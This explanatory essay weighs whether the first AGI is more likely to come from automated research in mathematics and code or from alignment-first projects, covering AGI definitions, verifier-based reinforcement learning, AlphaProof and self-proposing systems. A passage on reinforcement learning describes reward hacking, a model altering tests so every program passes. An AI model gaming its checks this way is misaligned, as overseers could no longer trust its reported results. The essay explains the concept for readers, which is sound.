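# Will the first AGI come from automated research in mathematics and technology, or from alignment work?

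## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies and what kind of project will produce the first one. Some expect it to come from systems that learn by solving mathematical and technical problems and then do research, including research on AI. Others have tried to start with safety, by choosing a design that people can trust and adding abilities only within it. The question is which approach will produce AGI first.

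The answer matters because the safety of the first AGI depends largely on who builds it and how they train it. Training shapes both what a system can do and what it tends to do when nobody is checking. Developers can look for bad tendencies afterwards and try to train them away, but by then the system may already be in wide use. An AGI could also do much of the work of designing later systems, so its faults could carry over to them.

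### How developers train these systems

Nearly all the systems relevant to the question are language models, programs that take in and produce text and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train these models in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each fragment from the preceding ones. If the model gave the actual next fragment a probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the penalty. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, since all of these help with prediction. The resulting model continues text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true.

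Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. People can give the reward by comparing answers and choosing the better one, but they are slow and expensive, and they cannot reliably mark work they do not understand. Some problems are checkable, meaning that a program, called a verifier, can mark answers right or wrong without a human. For software, the verifier can be a suite of tests. For a mathematical proof, the model can write in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step.

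Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and the verifier passes four. Training then makes the reasoning in those four more likely and the reasoning in the other twelve less likely. The common methods compare attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems near the limit of what the model can do. They also need a verifier that the model cannot fool. Otherwise the model can earn the reward for a correct program by altering the tests so that every program passes, which researchers call reward hacking.

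Reward hacking shows why the field separates capability from alignment. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. CBS News, in *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, quotes a looser definition from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who says alignment means getting the AI to "try to do the right thing by human standards". The word "try" is important because models with the same capability can differ in alignment. Of two models equally good at finding flaws in other people's software, one may report the flaws to the owner while the other uses them to break in.

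### What would count as the first AGI

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of his company's new model GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes AGI as a term from technical papers whose meaning has since shifted. The choice among published definitions affects which system would count as the first AGI, and in which year.

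One of the most demanding comes from a body that surveys experts and practised forecasters about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), counts a commercially available system as AGI if it meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
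- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this standard very hard to meet. A machine that surpasses all living mathematicians still fails if it is a mediocre negotiator, or if it does everything well but costs ten times as much as a person.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses quite different criteria. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass four tests:

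- a two-hour conversation in which human judges ask hard questions and try to unmask it as a machine;
- the assembly of an intricate model car, through a robot, from written instructions;
- an examination across many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each and 90% on average;
- a set of programming problems, 90% of them right at the first attempt.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this list is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. It also considers the list too loose, since nothing on it tests for long independent projects or new scientific ideas.

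The Forecasting Research Institute would count as AGI a system that does every office job better than nine professionals in ten, at a low price, but cannot control a robot arm. Metaculus would not. Only Metaculus would count a system that chats convincingly, builds the car and passes both examinations, but loses track of any project longer than a day. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave even odds of AGI by 2033, while the institute's median expert named 2050. The definitions probably account for part of that gap, though the two groups of people also differ.

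A third approach adapts the tests that psychologists use to measure human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests for it in ten parts worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in two parts and zero in one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares such definitions, identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent weakness of AI systems at the time. It also finds that this approach leaves out the ability to act independently, so a system could in principle score 100% and still need somebody to tell it what to do next.

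Looser standards give much earlier dates. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review by a professor of entrepreneurship, counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. The reviewer judges Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" an AGI by that standard. He asked it to set up a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him coming from a team of MBA students. He stopped the trial before any trading began, and he doubts that the model could yet run a business consistently by itself. The model therefore still falls well short of a standard that covers every office occupation.

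The choice of definition also favours one path or the other. The Metaculus criteria require robotic abilities, and it is far from obvious that practice at proofs and code supplies them. The Forecasting Research Institute's criteria require competence in trades where no verifier can check the work. By contrast, the essay *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* defines an AGI as a system that can do research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This definition itself favours the research path a little, although a system might acquire the skill through other training.

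"First" also has to refer to one system, so skills that a company has spread over several models do not add up to one general model. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed the solution within days of Huang's and Brockman's remarks. It attributed the proof to an unreleased internal model and used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and check it.

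### Three meanings of "arise from"

Saying that an AGI came from research in mathematics and technology can be a claim about its training. On this reading, the AGI came from the research path if most of its reinforcement learning used proofs, programs and other checkable problems, regardless of who designed it or why.

It can also be a claim about who does the research. In this sense, an AGI comes from automated research if AI systems did most of the work of choosing experiments, writing code and judging results. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of its model's share. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed about 80% of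 the speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). Yet METR also found that staff used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. On these accounts, people and AI systems shared the research in late 2026, and people still led most of it.

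Finally, "come from" can refer to what the project's founders set out to do and what they would give up to do it. Two companies may train models on the same problems with the same mix of staff and machines, one to sell software and the other because its founders believe that careful people should lead AI development.

These readings can lead to opposite answers about the same system. Anthropic's founders set the company up with safety as its stated purpose. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This suggests that the model practiced extensively on proofs and code, although performance is only indirect evidence about training. If a successor to that model became the first AGI, and AI systems had done most of the design, a supporter of the research path could correctly point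 to how it was trained and designed, and a supporter of alignment could correctly point to the company's purpose.

### Three meanings of "alignment work"

"Alignment work" is similarly ambiguous. In the strictest sense, deliberate alignment work means an alignment-first project, which starts from a safe design and builds capability only within it. If the design limits what the system can do, the project accepts the limit or looks for another safe design.

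Far more often, a developer adds alignment training to an already capable model. The developer pretrains the model, then trains it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth. CBS News reports that Anthropic's goal is for its models to be "helpful, honest and harmless". This work is also deliberate, and leading companies put real effort into it, but without it the model would still be capable, and more dangerous.

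Alignment can also serve as a condition for continuing a training run. The developer tests the model at set points during training and stops if the results are bad enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead describes testing a finished model before release. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and released the model. A condition on the training run is a much stronger commitment than a release test because it could prevent the system from being built, not just from being released.

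The question compares the research path with alignment-first projects. Adding alignment training to a capable model is not enough to make an AGI a product of alignment work, because almost any AGI from a large laboratory would then qualify and the question would be trivial. Conditions on training runs are an intermediate case, because a company on the research path could adopt them, and strict enough conditions would make its project close to alignment-first.

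### The argument for the research path

The case for expecting the first AGI to come from automated research rests on five premises. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, has argued for the mathematical part.

1. **Checkable problems allow training without human marking.** A verifier can mark as many attempts as there are computers to make them, so practice no longer depends on the time and skill of human markers.
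2. **Systems can supply their own problems.** A model, or a copy of it, can produce new problems at the right level of difficulty, so practice does not end when the human-written problems run out.
3. **The resulting skill transfers.** A system that gets better at proofs and programs also gets better at work that no verifier can mark, such as legal advice or management.
4. **Automated research speeds up AI itself.** Systems that are good at mathematics and code take over the work of AI researchers and produce better systems, which do the same work better still. This is the feedback loop.
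5. **Alignment-first projects are slower or smaller.** They have less money, fewer people or less computing power, or their designs cost them capability, so they reach AGI later if they reach it at all.

The argument can hold even if some of these premises are false. If practice at proofs does not make a model a better manager, an automated AI researcher might still discover a training method that does, and the feedback loop would then make up for the lack of transfer. But the argument does need the premise about alignment-first projects, because even a fast research path comes first only if no other path is faster.

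A separate claim is that an AGI from the research path would be safe only by luck or as a side effect, because a reward for correct proofs and working code favours honesty or restraint only where these help to earn it. This does not follow from the five premises, since someone could accept all of them and still expect alignment training, added along the way, to make the system safe. It is also possible to think that an AGI from this path would be dangerous but doubt that it will come first.

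## Why mathematics might produce a general reasoner first

Supporters of the research path need mathematics to be both easy to check automatically and so broad that a system which masters it can reason well about almost anything. Easy checking isn't enough by itself, because a program can score chess games as easily as it can check proofs, and few people expect a chess program to become generally intelligent.

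### Szegedy's argument

In a 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. He wrote that the best chance of achieving this was to create a superhuman mathematician first. The version published in 2020 is slightly more cautious, with an abstract that calls his route "a promising path", where the draft had said it might be the most promising one.

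Szegedy's argument begins with a very wide definition of mathematics, which covers whatever people can specify precisely. By this definition, an engineer who proves that a program never runs out of memory is doing mathematics, and so is a physicist who works out what a model predicts. If a system could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics, Szegedy would take that as a convincing demonstration of AGI. Such a system could probably learn all the sciences too, "once they are formalized precisely".

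Mathematics also offers very reliable grading. In Lean and other proof assistants, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Because the kernel stays small and fixed, people can build search programs of any complexity on top of it without risking correctness.

The difficulty is that in 2019 only a tiny part of mathematics had been written in formal languages, which a computer can check. Nearly everything else was in ordinary prose in papers and textbooks. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. A system could make up its own theorems, but it would need a measure of which ones were interesting, and Szegedy knew of none. It might also build definitions that people could not decipher. And someone would still have to formalize each new field by hand before the system could work in it.

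Szegedy concluded that the system has to learn to read ordinary mathematical text and translate it into formal statements and proofs, a task called autoformalization. He expected translation and proving to improve each other. A better translator supplies more statements to practise on, while a better prover can fill larger gaps in written arguments and help judge translations. Most statements in a textbook are true, so a translation is probably wrong if the prover refutes it and probably right if the prover finds a nontrivial proof. Szegedy saw no equivalent test for programs written from English descriptions, because the system can't check from the description whether its program does what the writer wanted.

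He also listed four ways in which the plan could fail:

- The first translator is too weak to start any improvement.
- Mistranslations slip through the filter and become training data, so the translations get steadily worse.
- The translator produces so many statements that the prover can never verify that progress stops.
- The system formalizes much of one field but never manages to move into another that is too different.

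To lower these risks, he proposed an indirect design, since he thought direct translation into formal statements was unlikely to work in practice. The system would look at a picture of a page and predict roughly where the formal statement should lie in a numerical space where similar statements sit close together. It would then derive true statements from known ones until some landed near that spot.

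Szegedy's forecast is hard to score because he spoke of a "human level" mathematical reasoner. The newsletter essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* asks whether there is exactly one such level. The question is harder because most experts, according to Szegedy's own paper, know only a handful of areas thoroughly. A machine that matched the typical specialist in every area would know more mathematics than anyone alive.

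A more serious problem is that Szegedy's argument requires somebody to formalize each science precisely. Patrick Shafto, who manages a programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence research agency DARPA, gives examples in his early 2026 slides, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. He considers quantum computing amenable to formalization, but not behavioural science, where theory is so limited that it is unclear what to formalize. He nevertheless sees the largest potential gain there. A manager's decision about whom to promote is hard to formalize for the same reason. Szegedy's argument therefore applies much better to engineering and the exact sciences than to the office jobs that the stricter definitions of AGI include.

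### Bubeck's argument

In the OpenAI podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (April 2026), Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who works at the company, gives a reason that does not depend on formal languages. A hard mathematical problem can take weeks or years of thought, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. A model that produces long correct proofs must therefore be able to notice and correct its mistakes, which is what people want from a reasoning model in any field.

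Small error rates compound over a long proof. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 500-step proof comes out right with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the model also catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 0.999, and the whole proof comes out right about 61% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but on long problems, finding and repairing mistakes still clearly helps far more than making each step slightly more accurate.

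Bubeck says only that OpenAI is "hoping" the habit of self-correction will carry over from mathematics to other domains. He compares this to schools teaching mathematics to children who will never write a proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports the same hope for fields from biology to materials science.

A weak point in the argument is that something outside the model may be finding the mistakes. Ernest Ryu, the other guest on the podcast, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization algorithm in 12 hours over three days. He says he acted as the verifier, correcting the model whenever it went wrong and steering it towards approaches he thought were new. The proof was sound, but Ryu supplied much of the skill that Bubeck credits to the model. A proof assistant can also catch mistakes, since it rejects an invalid step at once,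 so the model never has to detect the error itself.

Bubeck also says in OpenAI's podcast that the company's training techniques are general and that it does nothing very special for mathematics. He thinks progress shows up in mathematics partly because it is easy to measure there. This somewhat weakens the claim that mathematics causes general improvement, because if the same methods work everywhere, mathematics might only be where people notice the improvement first.

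### Training on answers that a program can mark

Both arguments rely on training that doesn't need a human to grade the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) describes the standard setup. The model receives a problem x and writes a text y containing its reasoning and a final answer. A verifier V gives the reward r = V(x, y), which is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The model is trained to maximize the average reward over all the problems.

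Most of the models examined had learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that compare several attempts at the same problem. After the verifier marks a group of attempts, GRPO computes an advantage for each, which measures how well it did relative to the group. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. The updated model then makes new attempts.

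The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. If all 8 fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

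A further rule keeps each adjustment small. For every fragment of text, the algorithm divides the probability under the new model by the probability under the old one. Once that ratio passes a fixed limit in the rewarded direction, such as 1.2 for a good attempt, the algorithm stops trying to move the probability further. Without this limit, one lucky group of attempts could change the model a lot.

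The method does not check why an answer was right, so every part of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including a detour that contributed nothing or a faulty step whose error happened to cancel out. Nobody marks the attempts, so the first premise of the case for the research path, that checkable problems allow training without human marking, is true of this method. But some of the human work has moved from marking answers to supplying them, because the method needs mathematical problems whose answers are known.

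### How AlphaProof learned from a proof checker

A proof checker needs only a statement and a proposed proof, so it doesn't require known answers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, the best-documented example of a system that uses a proof checker.

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. A position is the current state of a proof in Lean, which consists of the available assumptions and the goals still to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the score is that of the longest branch, which encourages the system to divide problems evenly.

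A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards the invalid ones and mostly explores the branches that look most promising. The network then trains only on the tactics in complete proofs, which improves its suggestions and lets later searches reach harder proofs.

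The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 examples of positions and moves in proofs that people had written. The main training needed far more problems than people had ever formalized, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language. It produced several translations of each, which gave about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each one. The program that handed out problems favoured ones that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, because AlphaProof learned little from those it always or never solved, much as GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

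For very hard problems, the researchers let AlphaProof continue training during the test. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof practised on these until it solved the original or ran out of computing time. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average computing budget per problem, measured in time on one TPU, a Google AI chip. The Olympiad set contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The Putnam set comes from an American undergraduate contest.

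| Method and budget per problem | Olympiad set | Putnam set |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training during the test, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training during the test, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best competing system that Hubert and colleagues list solved 5.3% of the Putnam set. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants have two days for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof needed two to three days of training for each one it solved. Experts also translated the problems into Lean for it.

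The work required a lot of compute, about 80,000 TPU-days for the main reinforcement learning and about 100,000 for translation. Translation thus took more compute than learning to prove theorems, which fits Szegedy's view that translation is the bottleneck.

His feedback loop appears in AlphaProof too. The translator began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. Later, it wrote new translations of problems whose correct translation was known, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove them equivalent to the known ones. Those that passed became training data, and the set of good examples grew to about 70,000. The prover thus improved the translator that supplied its problems. But this check worked only where a correct translation already existed, so the loop could not have run without people.

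Most of the failures Szegedy feared did not stop the project. Large language models solved the problem of a weak start because they had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, reported an early test in which such models translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly. AlphaProof's translator got 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems right at the first attempt, though the two sets of problems differ. It translated directly into formal statements, which Szegedy had thought unlikely to work.

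Mistranslations did little harm to the prover, because a wrong translation is still a formal statement that AlphaProof can train on, whether it is true or false. The errors matter when the goal is to prove a particular theorem. The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement as written, not that the statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. Shafto lists this problem as one of four open challenges for large-scale autoformalization. He describes the progress of 2025 as amazing but notes that people were still checking and correcting translations.

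The barrier between fields looks more real. AlphaProof's translator successfully translated 81.3% of the algebra problems in its Olympiad sample but only 33.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With its largest compute budget, the prover solved 72.6% of past Olympiad problems in algebra but only 20.3% in combinatorics, and both problems it failed at the 2024 contest were in combinatorics. If skill spreads so unevenly between two branches of school competition mathematics, we can't assume that it spreads easily from mathematics to management.

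Hubert and colleagues note a further limit, that competition problems use a fixed stock of known concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new ones. A proof checker cannot determine which new concepts are worth having, which is the problem of interestingness that led Szegedy to turn to human texts.

### Natural language or formal proof

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, several systems reached gold level at the 2025 IMO. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes one that solved five of the six problems and wrote its solutions as formal proofs. The paper reports that ByteDance also reached gold level with formal proofs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in natural language. Neither approach had a clear advantage on that test.

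Aristotle relies heavily on ordinary language. A language model first writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas, small results that build on one another. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean, and a search program similar to AlphaProof's tries to prove them. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model revises the plan based on which lemmas the search proved. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can also train on its own attempts during a test.

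The model's training suggests that the informal reasoning is useful. Early on, the team forced the model to write comments in ordinary language alongside its Lean code. Later they no longer needed to, because the model kept writing comments with reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended on formal proofs, so the comments presumably survived because they helped the model find proofs.

By late 2026 the most prominent results followed a similar division of labour. OpenAI, for example, formalized its proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem only after a model had found it, and Ryu reached his result in conversation with ChatGPT, without a proof assistant. The strongest systems therefore seem to work out their arguments mainly in natural language and use formal proof to confirm them. Formal proof may matter more in training than in the finished systems, but the companies disclose little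 about training, and Bubeck would not single out one cause when the podcast's host asked what had changed in 2025.

This is a mixed result for Szegedy's route. He was right that a mathematical system has to work with ordinary text and that translation and proof can support each other. But he put the formal reasoner at the centre and treated human text mostly as a supply of problems. In practice, the language model has become central and uses the proof checker as a tool. Szegedy has continued to promote formal methods as a source of reliable training data and a way to make AI safer, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*.

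The change makes the marking less reliable. Scientific American noted of OpenAI's result at the 2025 Olympiad that each problem requires a written proof several pages long, not a short numeric answer. A program can compare a number with the correct one, but it cannot mark a written proof that way. Hubert and colleagues report that developers instead either check final answers and ignore the reasoning, or compare the reasoning with a reference proof using systems that cannot be fully trusted. A developer who wants the kernel to guarantee that a proof is correct has to translate it into Lean first.

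Training in mathematics is more likely to produce a general reasoner if the model reasons in natural language. AlphaProof's network outputs Lean tactics, so it could not write a legal opinion no matter how good it became at algebra. A model that reasons about proofs in English uses the same words and many of the same methods when it reasons about contracts, so improving at one could improve it at the other.

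### Whether the training adds ability

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may add less than it appears to. A pretrained model can already produce a huge range of responses, a minority of them excellent. Training on checkable problems might teach it new ways to reason, or it might only make its existing good responses more frequent. In the latter case, pretraining on human text limits how well the model can reason, however much it practices on proofs.

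Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The usual score, pass@1, shows how well a model does on a typical attempt. With k in the hundreds, pass@k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

A made-up case with two problems shows how the two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model, which has only been through pretraining, solves each problem 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

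Yue and colleagues found this pattern across the models they tested. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematical benchmark. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as k rose. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

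With enough attempts, a model may hit the right number by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On an easier benchmark, the base model had answered 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The figure for the trained model was 23 out of 25. On problems from a hard American contest, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. These numbers are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for the base models' correct answers. Guessing is even less likely in programming, where a random program almost never passes all the tests.

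The formula for the advantage suggests why this happens. The model learns only from its own attempts, so training can't reward a solution until the model has found it. By contrast, the researchers found that a model can gain new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger model, which supplies solutions the weaker model would not have found.

It may still be possible to go beyond the base model, because practice on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. A model that learns to solve an easier problem may become able to solve a related one that it couldn't solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes this side of the dispute, claiming in its full title that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when the problems form a curriculum, meaning that they come in a planned order.

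AlphaProof provides some evidence for that view. Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the system from different stages of training and varied how much search each could use. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search, whereas Yue and colleagues found that a weaker model catches up when it gets more attempts. The kernel had checked every step, so AlphaProof's successes could not have been lucky guesses.

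The gains from AlphaProof's training during the test are weaker evidence, because that training used much more computing power than search did. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added about 4 percentage points between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, and about 5 between 12 hours of search and 500 days of training. This small difference hardly proves that the variants taught AlphaProof something that search could never have found.

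The two main results may be compatible. Yue and colleagues studied small training runs. One of their programming models trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps, whereas AlphaProof trained on 80 million problems for about a million steps. They limit their claim to current methods and suggest that larger scale and richer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Most likely, short runs mostly make existing skill more reliable, while very long runs on a wide range of problems can add to it. However, AlphaProof is one system in one formal language, and it started from a much weaker base than a modern general model does.

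Even if reinforcement learning only made existing skill more dependable, it would matter a great deal for the path to AGI. A base model that finds the right argument once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but nobody has such a checker for law or management. A model working in those fields has to be right on the first attempt or close to it, and the trained models did this better than the base models.

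## Systems that set themselves problems

AlphaProof practised on formal translations of problems that people had written. The second premise of the case for the research path is that a system can write its own problems instead. This is easy in chess and Go, because a program can play a copy of itself, which is always an equally strong opponent. Researchers call this self-play. Mathematics has no opponent, so the system's next problem must be chosen in some other way.

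### AM and PowerPlay

Douglas Lenat tried to automate that decision at Stanford in the mid-1970s. His program AM began with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for changing concepts, finding examples and judging what was interesting. It scored each task on a list of possible tasks and worked on the one with the highest score. AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But it couldn't prove anything, and after a while its new concepts became dull.

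In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's early success to the way it stored concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp resembles mathematics closely enough that a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful concept. Once the programs grew longer, such changes rarely produced anything useful. Lenat had also written the rules for judging which concepts were interesting with the early concepts in mind.

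A later proposal does without rules about what is interesting. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a method that keeps looking for the simplest problem its solver cannot yet solve. It starts with some solver s_0. At the start of round i, it has a solver s_(i−1) that can do all the earlier tasks, T_1 to T_(i−1). The round then goes as follows:

1. A search algorithm generates a candidate program p and gives it limited time for the next three steps, which p may take in any order.
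2. p invents a task T.
3. p modifies the solver s_(i−1) to produce a new version, q.
4. p tries to show that s_(i−1) cannot solve T, and that q can solve both T and all the earlier tasks.
5. If p fails, the search generates another candidate. If p succeeds, T becomes T_i, q becomes s_i, and the next round begins.

"Simplest" here means quickest to find. The search favours pairs of tasks and solver changes that have short descriptions and are fast to check, and it accepts the first pair that passes. A new task can also be an old one that must be solved with less time or memory, so making the solver more efficient counts as progress. Copying an input to the output is an acceptable task at first, but copying tasks no longer qualify once the solver can copy in general.

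PowerPlay thus guarantees that every accepted task is new and solvable and that the solver can still solve all earlier tasks, but not that the tasks are useful. A task such as answering one arbitrary pattern with another can meet every condition and is quick to invent. Schmidhuber expects solvers to reuse old skills in new tasks, but he has only what he calls a "biologically inspired hope" that they will then solve problems set from outside more easily.

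In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that AI systems are close to exhausting what human data can teach them in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that further progress will come from data the systems generate by acting and observing the results. AlphaProof, one of their examples, found its own proofs, but people wrote its problems, so it supports only half of the second premise.

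### One model in two roles

Recent systems use one language model both to write problems, as the proposer, and to attempt them, as the solver. A program marks the attempts, and the share of correct ones shows how hard the problem is for the solver at that stage. The proposer receives a reward only for problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always, because the solver learns little from the rest.

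*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) describes a system that sets itself coding problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever is missing. If the program sorts lists, for example, the solver may have to predict the output for [3, 1, 2], find an input that gives [1, 2, 3], or write a sorting program from a few examples and a short description.

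Python runs the proposer's program to find the right output, so nobody has to supply the answers. It also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

If r is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if r = 0 or r = 1,
- 1 − r otherwise.

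The proposer gets 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 7/8 when the solver succeeds in 1 of 8 attempts.

Under this formula, the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about one time in four. Harder problems earn more if the solver gets them right at least once, but they earn nothing if the solver fails all eight attempts, which is what usually happens with a problem it gets right 1% of the time. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This is about 0.07 when p is 1% and 0.53 when p is 1/8, and it peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 26%.

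Zhao and colleagues trained models of several sizes this way. Each score below averages a model's results on three coding benchmarks and six mathematical ones, with coding and mathematics weighted equally.

| Starting model | Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
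| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

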